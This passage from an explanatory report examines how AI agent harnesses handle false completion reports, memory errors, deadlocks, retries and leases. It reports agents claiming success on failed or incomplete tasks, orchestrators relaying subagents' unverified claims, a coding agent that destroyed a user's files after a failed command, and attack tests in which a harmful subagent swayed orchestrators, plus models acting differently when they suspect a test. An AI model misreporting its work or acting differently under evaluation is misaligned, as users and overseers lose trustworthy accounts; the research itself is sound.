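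The rise in the misleading share has at least two plausible causes. The average run with subagents touched 97.3% of the files, so the remaining gaps were smaller and easier to overlook. A parent agent may also repeat a subagent's report of "all files reviewed". Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### The chance that a "done" is false

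Suppose that agents fail a share *p* of their tasks. They report a share *f* of the failures as done, and a share *s* of the successes. Then

chance that a "done" is false = *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

In tau2-bench, 1,730 of 9,876 runs failed, and the agents claimed success in 616 of those. Advani didn't count how many successful runs also ended with a claim of completion. If all 8,146 did, a harness would have received 8,762 reports of "done", and 7% of them would have been false. If only 80% of the successful runs did, 8.6% of the reports would have been false. If the agents claimed success in every successful run and in all 361 ambiguous failures, 10.7% would have been false.

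The same calculation for the other data gives very different results:

| Setting | Tasks that failed | Failures reported as done | Reports of "done" that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, telecom | 11% | 3% | 0.4% |
| tau2-bench, airline | 22% | 45% | 11% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 22% | 47% | 12% |
| Robot swapping objects, DeepSeek V3.1 | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| OverclaimBench | 68% | 80% | 63% |
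| AppWorld, two agent designs | 76% | 76% | 71% |

Most of the difference comes from how often the agents failed (the first column of figures), because an agent that rarely fails has few failures to misreport. In AppWorld, the agents wrote `success` 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were false. Had they failed only 17.5% of their tasks, as the tau2-bench agents did, and misreported the same share of their failures, about 14% of their `success` reports would have been false.

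Some of the remaining difference comes from how the benchmarks define failure. A tau2-bench run fails when the environment ends up in the wrong state. An OverclaimBench run counts as incomplete when the agent leaves any file unopened, even if the review is useful, and silence about the unopened files counts as a "done" in the 63% figure. If only explicit claims count, the share is at least 53%. It is 53% if all 366 agents that opened every file said they had, and higher if some did not.

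Based on the table, a harness that recorded every finished run as a success would be wrong 17.5% of the time in tau2-bench. It could cut that to about 7% by reading the agent's last message. In OverclaimBench, the same step would only reduce the error from 68% to 63%, because so few agents admitted a gap.

These percentages don't apply to other products with different tasks. A builder can estimate the rate for their own product by checking a sample of tasks the harness recorded as done by hand. If 14 of 200 such records were false, the true rate would probably lie between 4% and 11%.

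Such a rate is harder to calculate from real use. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where an agent departed from what its user wanted. False reports are therefore a common kind of trouble, but we can't calculate the chance that any one report is wrong without a count of the accurate reports.

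### Why telecom agents seldom claimed false success

In tau2-bench's airline and retail domains, only the agent can change the environment. In telecom, a "dual-control" domain, the simulated customer can also change the environment and check its state. Only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes.

An independent check could produce this result in two ways, and a harness would benefit from either. The customer might tell the agent that the phone still doesn't work, so the agent knows this before it closes the conversation. Or the agent might claim success and the customer might object, so the false claim is no longer the last message and the phrase search doesn't count it.

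But telecom differs from the other domains in more than the customer's ability to check, because its tasks are different and its agents failed half as often. Wording may also explain part of the gap. Several of Advani's phrases concern refunds, bookings and orders, and a telecom agent that falsely announces a working connection may use none of them. Wording can't explain the whole gap, though, since the false-success share would still be only 21% if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success. Transfers are harder to rule out. The search counts "transferring you to a human" as an honest failure, so if troubleshooting more often ends in a transfer, telecom would have fewer false successes even if the customer checked nothing.

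Advani presents the effect of checking as a hypothesis because the data contain only one dual-control domain. A direct test would run the same telecom tasks with and without the customer's ability to check. Until someone runs that test, the 3% is a reason to try independent checks but a poor basis for predicting how much they will help.

### Do stronger models remove the problem?

Stronger models fail less often, and that alone makes their claims of success more reliable. In OverclaimBench, 71% of Claude Sonnet 5's reports that admitted no gap were incomplete, against 48% for the more capable Opus 5 and 46% for Fable 5, which is also more capable than Sonnet 5. But when models had left files unread, Smyth and colleagues found no clear effect of capability on whether they said so, in either the Claude or the GPT family. Better models therefore reduce *p* in the formula without necessarily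 reducing *f*.

The tau2-bench results support the same conclusion. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In the Qwen runs that Advani inspected, the reasoning contained arguments that the requested action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. The wide spread between models of roughly the same generation suggests that training strongly affects how often an agent reports its failures.

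Smyth and colleagues suspect that training can encourage models to overstate their work, because a grader that sees only the final report may score one that admits a gap lower than one that claims to be complete. They didn't test this, but OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Training on impossible tasks may not teach a model to be candid about a long task that it could have finished.

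AI companies now look for false reports themselves and describe them in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

The evidence on later models is less direct. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6-sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra was flagged about half as often for serious misaligned behaviour. The comparison also covers misaligned behaviour other than overclaiming, so false reports may have fallen by more or less than half. Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often follows instructions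 to assert things it knows to be false.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little about how large the influence was or in which direction it went. If models report more carefully when they suspect a test, they will make false reports more often in ordinary use than the published scores suggest.

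## How does one wrong entry spread through a run?

A harness puts parts of its record back into the prompt, and the model plans its next steps from them. If one entry is false, the model can take actions that make sense given the record but are wrong for the environment. The harness then records the results of those actions.

### From a wrong status to a published report

Suppose the 1,000 rows in the running example are customers, and the report gives their average yearly spending. The harness has marked the import as completed, although it stopped after 600 rows. The run could then go like this:

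1. The harness unblocks the report task. The next prompt lists the import as "completed", with nothing to show whether that status came from a row count or from the model.
2. The model plans the report. It doesn't plan to count the rows, because the list shows the import as finished.
3. The model's query computes the average without an error. The database can average 600 rows as easily as 1,000.
4. The agent publishes the report, and the server returns a success code. The harness marks the report task as completed, which is correct, since a report now exists.
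5. The harness compacts the conversation. The summary states that the agent imported 1,000 customers and published the report. The tool response that mentioned 600 rows is no longer in the prompt.
6. The agent asks one subagent to email the figures "for all 1,000 customers" and another to delete the source file, which nobody seems to need any more.

Every step after the import passes its own test. The query runs, the server accepts the report and the email goes out. A row count would expose the error at any point. A second import would fix it until the subagent deletes the source file, after which the data on the other 400 customers might be gone.

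The published report also makes the false entry look better supported than it is. If a user asks whether the import worked, the agent can point to a report on 1,000 customers, but that number comes from the same false entry.

Coding agents have made similar mistakes in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a different branch, so the user didn't get the change. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version of the software. A later agent reading either report would find a false claim alongside real evidence of success.

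### How long false entries last

*MemDoctor* (2026) replaced values in agents' memories with false ones during long dialogues, using Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open-weight model. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the altered values were still in memory. The alterations raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of those wrong answers cited the altered entry.

Altered values raised the failure rate by 68 points when the model had no other evidence to consult, but by only 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. This suggests that much of the harm in the import example comes from compaction, which removes the tool response that contradicts the false "completed".

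An agent can also copy a false entry into later ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that only affects later behaviour from one that the agent also writes into a new summary or rule. Suppose an agent wrongly notes that "the import tool is reliable, no need to count rows". In the next session it skips the count, so the transcript shows another import with no visible errors. If the agent then draws lessons from that transcript, it may write the same rule again. A developer who deletes the first note would leave the second in place.

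False reports of failure can last just as long. In an example from *Belief Memory* (2026), an agent's calls to a service time out several times, and the agent stores the conclusion that the service has failed. It then avoids the service in later sessions, so it never makes the call that would show the service works again.

Correcting the agent in conversation may not be enough to stop a wrong entry from spreading. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced errors over several turns and found that they usually spread more through memory updates than through the conversation. Repairing the memory reduced later errors more than repairing the conversation did, and repairing both removed nearly all of them. The experiments used chat models with long-term memory but no task list or environment to change, so they support the idea that errors spread through memory but don't show how often this happens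 in agent harnesses.

### The chance that a record is still correct

Suppose that each step adds a false entry with probability *q*, and that nothing ever corrects one. After *n* steps, the chance that the record is still entirely correct is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 2% and *n* = 50, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The chance drops below one half at step 35.

The formula makes three assumptions that aren't quite true: *q* is the same at every step, *q* is the same in every task, and a false entry doesn't make another more likely.

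The chance *q* of a wrong entry at each step varies with the difficulty of the task. If *q* is 0 for half of an agent's tasks and 4% for the other half, the average is still 2%, but 56% of 50-step runs end with a correct record, compared with 36% if *q* were 2% for every task. All the errors occur in the harder half, where only 13% of runs stay correct.

One error also makes others more likely. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied multi-round debates among several models. After agreeing too early, the models were 2.79 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as in comparable rounds of other debates. If false entries cluster like this, a builder who estimates *q* by averaging over all steps will count many errors that followed from earlier ones. The formula will then predict too few fully correct runs, and it won't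 show how many errors the other runs contain.

The risk may also be highest near the start. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate the full logs of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and locate the first fault that led to each failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. If *q* were a constant 2%, half of the 50-step runs that go wrong would do so by step 19, or 38% of the way through. Part of the difference probably comes from looking only at failed runs, because an early fault has more time to cause a failure. Because the gap between fault and visible failure is so long, the step where a run visibly breaks is usually a poor place for builders to look for the cause.

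### When an orchestrator repeats a subagent's claim

Delegation lets a false entry spread from one agent to another. An orchestrator can include it in a subagent's instructions, or a subagent can include it in the result it returns.

*Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that orchestrators, when writing instructions for search agents, often add details the user never gave. For books published after its training cutoff, only 4–6% of the information GPT-5 added about the medium was correct. The search agent can't tell invented details from the user's own words. In another case, a search agent guessed "1913" and the orchestrator gave it as the final answer.

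An orchestrator often follows a subagent's false claim even when it has evidence against it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested 16 combinations of model and harness in which an orchestrator managed four subagents, one of them with a harmful goal. When another subagent's evidence contradicted the harmful subagent, the orchestrator still took the harmful subagent's advice or let it act in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates from 48% to 100% across the systems. In tasks where the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, a safer response was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time.

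In one run, a user wanted to free up disk space, and a subagent ran a cleaning script that deleted every cache directory. Another subagent checked the script only after the deletion, and the task was still marked successful.

These are attack tests, and the researchers sometimes changed the labels that told the orchestrator which model each subagent was, so the 72.0% isn't an estimate for honest mistakes such as a miscounted import. But Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them, which shows that the problem isn't confined to attacks. The results also suggest that asking more subagents does little to help if the orchestrator can still ignore their answers.

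Sometimes the orchestrator never sees evidence against a wrong entry because a subagent leaves it out of its summary. In a security test described in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), an orchestrator that opened a forged file itself noticed every time that the file's origin was missing, but weaker subagents mentioned this in only 96 of 180 summaries.

### Gemini and the missing tea

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the harness and what went wrong.

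In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants a special item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. The model mistakenly treated TEA as necessary several times, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard. The mistake probably came from training data about the remakes rather than from a wrong tool response.

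Zhang's harness read the game's memory directly and built a map from it, marking each explored tile with its type and the number of visits. It also kept the model's own goals (a primary, a secondary and a tertiary one, plus several extra) and summaries of past play, which it produced every 100 turns and compressed again every 1,000. If the model was mistaken about the map, the next prompt would include a fresh reading from the game, but a mistaken goal would be repeated as the model had written it.

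Google calls the result "context poisoning". Once false information about the game has entered the goals and summaries, it can take a very long time to remove, and the model may keep pursuing something impossible. In one case, the model's idea for getting a guard to move was to walk into a house and out again.

Every 25 turns, the harness had a second instance of Gemini read the same context and try to point out hallucinations. But Google lists this reviewer among the causes of the fixations. It had the same training as the player and read the same goals, so it was unlikely to discover that TEA didn't exist.

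Searching the fixed list of items in the game's code would have exposed the error, because the list contains no TEA. The harness could also have had the agent offer the guard a drink and then checked the game's memory to see whether the player could pass. Both checks are less obvious than counting rows because the false entry concerned the game's rules, not its current state. A false entry such as "I already have the key" would have been easy to compare with the player's inventory.

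For a second run, the prompt instructed the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to have prevented several such errors, though Google notes that it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge. The second run took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first, but it also used a finished harness and a later version of the model, so the speedup can't be attributed to the new instruction alone.

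### The folder that Gemini CLI didn't create

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files into another folder, called "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's own account of what followed:

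1. The agent ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the model took it as a success.
2. Believing that the folder existed, the model issued commands to move the files there.
3. Gupta looked for the new folder and couldn't find it, so he asked the agent to undo the changes.
4. The agent tried to fetch the files from the folder, which didn't exist. It then told Gupta that it had lost his data.

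The harness used the transcript as its record here. The transcript did not distinguish between the agent running `mkdir` and the folder existing, and each later command needed the folder to exist.

How the files disappeared is less certain. According to Gupta, Windows renames a file when its destination folder doesn't exist, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one commenter objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name. Another pointed out that the last file should have survived under the new name, yet the folder listing didn't show it. Gupta had written that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command and had used AI to help with the analysis. The agent's confession doesn't settle the matter either, since it is another self-report, in which the agent said only that `mkdir` "likely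 failed silently".

If the folder was missing, as Gupta and the agent both concluded, checking for it after `mkdir` would have caught the error before any file moved. Gupta calls this a "read-after-write" check. The agent may not have been able to do this, because the new folder belonged next to the project folder, and the agent told Gupta that security limits kept it from searching outside the project. In that case, the harness's own code would have had to check for the folder or block the move to a place the agent couldn't inspect.

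### When errors correct themselves

Many false entries do little harm because a later step visibly fails. If the import had failed before the agent created the table, the report query would have returned "no such table", and the model would probably have gone back to fix it. But with 600 rows in the table, the query runs without an error. Partial results are therefore more dangerous than missing ones, at least when later steps can run on incomplete data.

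An obvious error also has to appear early enough to prevent the damage. In Gupta's case, the failed attempt to retrieve the files revealed that the folder was missing, but only after the files were gone.

Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates between models. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the successful and the failed debates, but failures to recover from an error appeared in 37% of the successful ones and 94% of the failed ones. Giving the models access to documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three to seven models made no significant difference. Recovery in most debates needs only a new answer because they don't change an outside environment, but an agent that has already acted on an error, for example by sending an email, also has to repair the effects of that action.

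To add correction to the simple model, let *c* be the chance that a step exposes an existing error and the harness repairs the record, and let *q* be the chance that a step introduces an error. Over a long run, the chance that the record is correct settles at *c* / (*c* + *q*). With *q* = 2% and *c* = 10%, that is 83%, compared with 36% after 50 steps without correction. A check that misses most errors on each pass still helps a great deal if it keeps running and doesn't miss the same errors every time.

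The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied show how low *c* can be. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. The sample leaves out every run in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered, so agents in general do better than this. Still, these runs show that evidence in the transcript doesn't correct a wrong entry unless something compares it with the record and changes the entry.

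Going back to an earlier version of the record is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Correcting the original entry also leaves the errors it caused in place. If someone counts the rows and sets the import back to "in progress", the published report still contains an average over 600 customers, and the summary still refers to 1,000. A harness that lists the report as dependent on the import could at least reopen the report task. It couldn't trace the error to the email or to a sentence in an agent's notes unless it had recorded where each of them got its information.

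## How can a wrong or missing report bring a run to a halt?

A missing "completed" stops a run that should continue, the opposite of what a false one does. Suppose the agent imports all 1,000 customers but never updates the import task's status. The table is correct, but the report task stays blocked because the harness is waiting for a status change that nobody will make.

Engineers often call any standstill like this a deadlock. It helps to separate four outcomes, because they need different repairs:

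| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict deadlock | Agents wait for one another in a circle | One agent has locked the table and needs the source file, while another has locked the source file and needs the table |
| Missing report | Someone waits for an event that won't come | The import is finished, but its status stays "in progress" |
| Livelock | Agents keep working but get no closer to finishing | The harness restarts the import every five minutes, and it fails the same way each time |
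| Early stop | The run ends with work outstanding | The lead agent declares the job finished before anyone has published the report |

It is hard to find out how common each outcome is. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) sorted 944 issue reports from 21 projects and found that orchestration and execution problems were the most common. But that category is broad and includes, for example, a manager agent that passed structured data where the software expected text.

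### Circles of waiting

The standard account of deadlock comes from operating systems. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that must all hold:

1. **Mutual exclusion**: tasks claim exclusive control of the resources they need.
2. **Wait for**: tasks keep the resources they already have while waiting for more.
3. **No preemption**: nobody can take a resource from a task until the task has finished with it.
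4. **Circular wait**: each task in a closed chain holds something that the next one is requesting.

A resource can be a device, a program, a table or a file, so the conditions apply to agents that lock files.

A waits-for graph makes the fourth condition easy to test. It has a dot for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs. If agent A has the table and needs the source file, and agent B has the source file and needs the table, arrows run in both directions between them. According to Temple University's *CIS 307*, when there is only one of each resource, there is a deadlock if and only if the graph contains a loop. With several interchangeable copies of a resource, a loop may be harmless, because an agent outside the loop may release a copy.

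The graph for the unreported import has no loop. An arrow runs from the agent waiting to publish the report to the agent that did the import, which has finished and isn't waiting for anything. A program that looks for loops would therefore miss the problem.

A wrong record can also add a false arrow to the graph. If an agent finishes with a file but doesn't release its lock, as happened at Cursor, the other agents wait for a file that nobody is using.

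Coffman and colleagues describe three ways to prevent deadlock, each of which removes one condition that deadlock requires. A task can request everything it needs at once, but then some resources sit unused, and an agent often doesn't know at the start which files it will edit. A task can give up the resources it has when it can't get the next one, which is awkward if it has half-edited a file. Or every task can claim resources in the same fixed order, such as the table before the source file. The last option suits a harness best, because its code can enforce the order without relying on the model to remember it.

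The alternative is to let deadlocks happen, then kill a task and restart it. A University of Virginia course text describes this as the more common approach in operating systems when fixed rules aren't enough. This is riskier with agents, because killing an agent frees its locks but doesn't undo the emails it has sent or the rows it has inserted.

### The dining philosophers, played by language models

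*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests whether language models avoid deadlock in a classic puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat.

Each philosopher was a separate instance of the same model. On each turn it saw the state of its own two forks and chose to grab the left one, grab the right one, release what it held, or wait. A philosopher with both forks ate and then released them automatically. Episodes lasted up to 30 steps. In simultaneous mode, all the philosophers chose before seeing what the others did. In sequential mode, they acted one at a time, and each saw the result of the previous move.

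The default prompt named deadlock and told the models to avoid it. These are the shares of episodes that ended in deadlock, with 20 or 30 episodes per figure:

| Model | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |
| Random legal moves | 13.3% | 0% |

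No model did better than random moves in simultaneous mode, although there were too few episodes to tell GPT-5.2's result apart from random. Models that reason alike tend to make the same move at the same time, and random choice avoids this.

The benchmark also counts an episode as a deadlock if time runs out before the philosophers have eaten enough, and the sequential results for Claude and Grok reflect this rule rather than circles of waiting. In its deadlocked episodes, Claude chose to wait on about 36% of its turns, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same mode, and most of these episodes reached the time limit. The simultaneous figures may also overstate permanent deadlock, because the benchmark counts one as soon as the philosophers hold every fork and nobody has two, even though one of them could still release a fork on the next turn.

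The researchers then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash in simultaneous mode and changed the conditions around it:

| Change | Deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% |
| Prompt with the rules but no goal | 100% |
| Prompt that asks the model to predict its neighbours' moves | 5.0% |
| Prompt that tells the model to wait a turn or two at times | 0% |
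| Prompt that sets which fork to take first by seat number | 0% |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85.0% |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90.0% |
| Memory of three steps and one round of messages | 80.0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% |

The seat-number rule works by preventing a full circle in which every philosopher holds one fork and waits for another. Even-numbered philosophers reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, so some neighbours compete for the same first fork, and whoever misses it waits without holding one. With five philosophers, the rule also produced the most meals of any condition but distributed them least evenly. Three rounds of messages worked equally well against deadlock but took four to five times as many model calls. Larger groups deadlocked less often because the full circle is only one of many possible arrangements, and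 it becomes rarer as the table grows.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol around a model determines whether it deadlocks. The evidence is strong for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose deadlock rate fell from 90% to 0% after they added one paragraph to its prompt. They didn't test the other models with these prompts, and a result of 0% in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. They also tested Llama 4 Maverick with one round of messages, where it deadlocked slightly more often (93.3%), and with ten philosophers, where it deadlocked much less often (16.7%).

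DPBench measures coordination, not trust in self-reports. The software told each philosopher the true state of its forks, so none could be misled about them. The closest thing to a self-report was a message announcing a plan. With three rounds of messages, Gemini did what it had announced 76.2% of the time, so a harness that recorded its announced moves as actual moves would have been wrong roughly a quarter of the time.

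### When finished work never gets reported

When a Claude Code teammate forgets to mark a finished task as completed, the tasks that depend on it stay blocked, as Anthropic warns. In the import example, the two possible errors have opposite effects:

| Rows in the table | Recorded status of the import | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Completed | An agent publishes it with the wrong average |
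| 1,000 | In progress | Nobody can start it |

For the second case, Anthropic advises checking whether the work is done, then correcting the status by hand or having the lead nudge the teammate. The teammate's final answer may read "All 1,000 rows imported" while the list still shows the import in progress, but using that mismatch to fix the status relies on the lead model detecting an update that the teammate failed to make.

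Ordinary code could detect the same mismatch. Claude Code has a hook, `TeammateIdle`, that runs when a teammate is about to go idle and can send it back to work with a message. A user could write a `TeammateIdle` hook that checks for unfinished tasks assigned to the teammate. The hook would need to limit how many times it sends the teammate back, because otherwise a missing report would become a livelock if the import can't succeed.

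A harness that has to fill in a missing status needs evidence of the work, such as a row count. Teammates also stop when they hit errors, so it isn't safe to mark a task as completed whenever a teammate goes idle, or to unblock the report after an hour's silence, even though either rule would be simpler and would end the wait. If the import had stopped at 600 rows, the first rule would have falsely marked it as "completed", and a wrong report would have been published.

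Sometimes the agent that should send the report no longer exists, because the user resumed a session and its teammates weren't restored. Anthropic warns that the lead may still try to message them. An import that one of them left marked "in progress" will stay that way until the lead starts a new teammate or someone corrects the task list.

If the lead stops while tasks remain open, Anthropic suggests telling it to keep going. A harness could keep the run from ending until every task on the list is marked complete, but then one finished task whose status hasn't been updated would hold up the run.

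### Retrying without progress

A missing report has a different effect in Symphony, the orchestrator for Codex agents that Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) introduced in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*. Symphony regularly reads tickets from an issue tracker and assigns agents to them, but it generally relies on the agents to change a ticket's status. If the ticket is still in an active state after an agent's session ends, Symphony restarts the agent, according to Mintlify's guide to the software.

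If the import were a Symphony ticket and the agent forgot to update it, the harness would send an agent to do the import again. That agent might see the 1,000 rows and correct the ticket, or it might import them a second time.

One user described a ticket that Symphony retried about every five minutes without producing anything:

1. Symphony ran a setup script that should have copied the project's code into a working folder. The folder ended up with an empty `.git` directory, so Git didn't recognise it as a repository.
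2. Symphony started the agent anyway. The agent tried to work around the broken folder by creating a branch through a connection to GitHub.
3. One of the agent's tools then asked for input from a user. The agent was running unattended, so nobody answered.
4. After 306 seconds without activity, Symphony classed the agent as stalled and scheduled another attempt 10 seconds later.

The cycle repeated many times. Symphony and the issue tracker both still showed the ticket as in progress, although no branch or pull request existed. Each cycle took at least 316 seconds, so Symphony could make up to 11 attempts an hour, and each one used tokens.

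Within each attempt, the agent waited for an answer that couldn't come. The timeout ended that wait, but the retry led to the same broken setup, so the run as a whole was a livelock. The user thought their own configuration might be partly to blame. Even so, the harness had two signs that another attempt wouldn't help: a folder that wasn't a repository and a request that needed a person. The user proposed marking the ticket as blocked and stopping if either sign appeared.

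Retries help when the cause is temporary, such as a lost connection. For other causes, a harness needs a limit based on results. For example, it could stop after three attempts in a row that leave the files and branches unchanged. Longer pauses between attempts would lower the bill but wouldn't help complete the ticket.

### Is the agent dead or slow?

A user's forum post, *Codex stuck on "working" indefinitely, no token usage, no progress, no reconnect*, describes tasks that showed "working" for more than four hours with no output, no error and no tokens used. The user suspected that the service had never processed the request. A harness can't confirm this from silence alone, because a slow server and a lost request look the same until a reply arrives.

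Theorists of distributed systems often start from the difficulty of telling a dead process from a slow one. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) assumes that processes have no synchronised clocks, that messages may take arbitrarily long, and that no process can detect another's death. It proves that no deterministic protocol can then guarantee that the processes will agree on a yes-or-no decision if even one of them may stop without warning. The proof shows that the system can start in a state where both answers are still possible, and that some order of steps and message deliveries keeps both possible for ever.

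The theorem's starting assumption applies to agents. Without some limit on how long a reply can take, waiting longer never proves that an agent is dead. A harness need not hang, though, because it has clocks and one orchestrator can decide a task's status without a vote. Fischer and colleagues point out that the result doesn't rule out solutions in practice.

In practice, a harness detects dead agents with a timeout, which Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, calls "just a guess that something is wrong". Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), show how to work with such guesses. They judge a failure detector by its *completeness*, whether it eventually suspects every crashed process, and its *accuracy*, how well it limits false suspicions. A shorter timeout finds dead agents sooner but wrongly suspects more slow ones.

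They outline a detector based on heartbeats, regular messages a process sends to show that it is still running. If a heartbeat is late, the detector lists the process as a suspect. If the heartbeat then arrives, the detector removes the process from the list and allows it more time in future. The developers of Marcus, the orchestrator with progress-based leases, made a similar correction by hand when they lengthened a time limit that had caused agents running long tests to lose their tasks.

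In Chandra and Toueg's algorithms, a false suspicion can delay a decision but can't make two processes decide differently. A harness that reassigns a silent agent's task lacks this protection, since a false suspicion leaves two agents doing the same import. Isis, an older system they mention, solved this by forcing any suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. A harness can do the same with an agent on its own machine by killing the process before reassigning the task, although this doesn't recall requests the agent has already sent.

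A harness can check directly whether a local agent's program is running. *Orchestrator Tick Loop Lifecycle* describes an orchestrator that looks up each agent's process ID to find dead agents and separately uses timeouts to find stalled ones. The lookup doesn't show whether the remote server running the model is still working on a reply.

Heartbeats also show only activity, not progress. An agent that reruns the same failing import every minute would never trigger a stall timeout like Symphony's. If a background part of the harness sends the heartbeats, they may continue while the model call hangs. To detect progress, the harness has to check something the work should change, such as the number of rows. That doesn't work for every task, because an agent that spends ten minutes reading files may be making progress without changing anything.

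### A lease that expires during a model call

A lease puts a time limit on a claim. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of shared files. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server won't let anyone else change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes, the others wait only until the lease runs out.

As with a timeout, the length of a lease is a compromise. A shorter lease reduces the wait after a crash but has to be renewed more often. In the system that Gray and Cheriton studied, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent by 90% compared with using no leases, and longer leases reduced it only slightly more. Ten seconds would be far too short for most agents, because a single model call can last for minutes, and an agent that renews its lease through tool calls can't renew it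 during the call.

Suppose an orchestrator gives out leases of 300 seconds, and each new lease comes with a number, called a token, that is higher than the last:

| Time | What happens | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Agent A claims the import and gets token 33 | 0 |
| 40 s | The import stops with "600 of 1,000 rows inserted", and the harness calls A's model to decide what to do | 600 |
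| 300 s | A's lease expires while the model call is still running | 600 |
| 310 s | Agent B claims the import and gets token 34 | 600 |
| 330 s | B counts the rows and imports the missing 400 | 1,000 |
| 440 s | A's model call returns with a request to import the missing 400 rows, and the harness runs it | 1,400 |

Both agents acted sensibly on the information they had. A's figure of 600 was correct when its model call began but out of date when the harness acted on it. The table now lists 400 customers twice, unless the database rejects duplicates, and the average in the report will be wrong again.

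The numbers 33 and 34 come from Kleppmann, who describes the same sequence with a program that pauses while holding a lease. His remedy is to use the numbers as *fencing tokens*. Every request to the database carries its agent's token, and the database rejects any request whose token is lower than the highest it has received. At 440 seconds it has already received 34, so it rejects A's request and the table stays at 1,000 rows. Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between servers, documents a lock that works this way. A client that misses its heartbeats loses the lock, and the shared service then rejects its late write.

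The rule protects the data only once the database has received the new token. If B counted the rows without sending its token, A's request could still arrive between B's count and B's import, and both agents would add the same 400 rows. Kleppmann therefore recommends using the token for every access under the lock, including reads.

Many services that agents use, such as email, can't check a token. The harness can instead check the lease itself just before each tool call. At 440 seconds it would find A's lease expired and refuse the call. Kleppmann warns that such a check isn't safe on its own, because the program may pause between the check and the write, or the network may delay the request. He cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late. The check is still useful for agents, because the gap it leaves is usually much shorter than the model call it covers.

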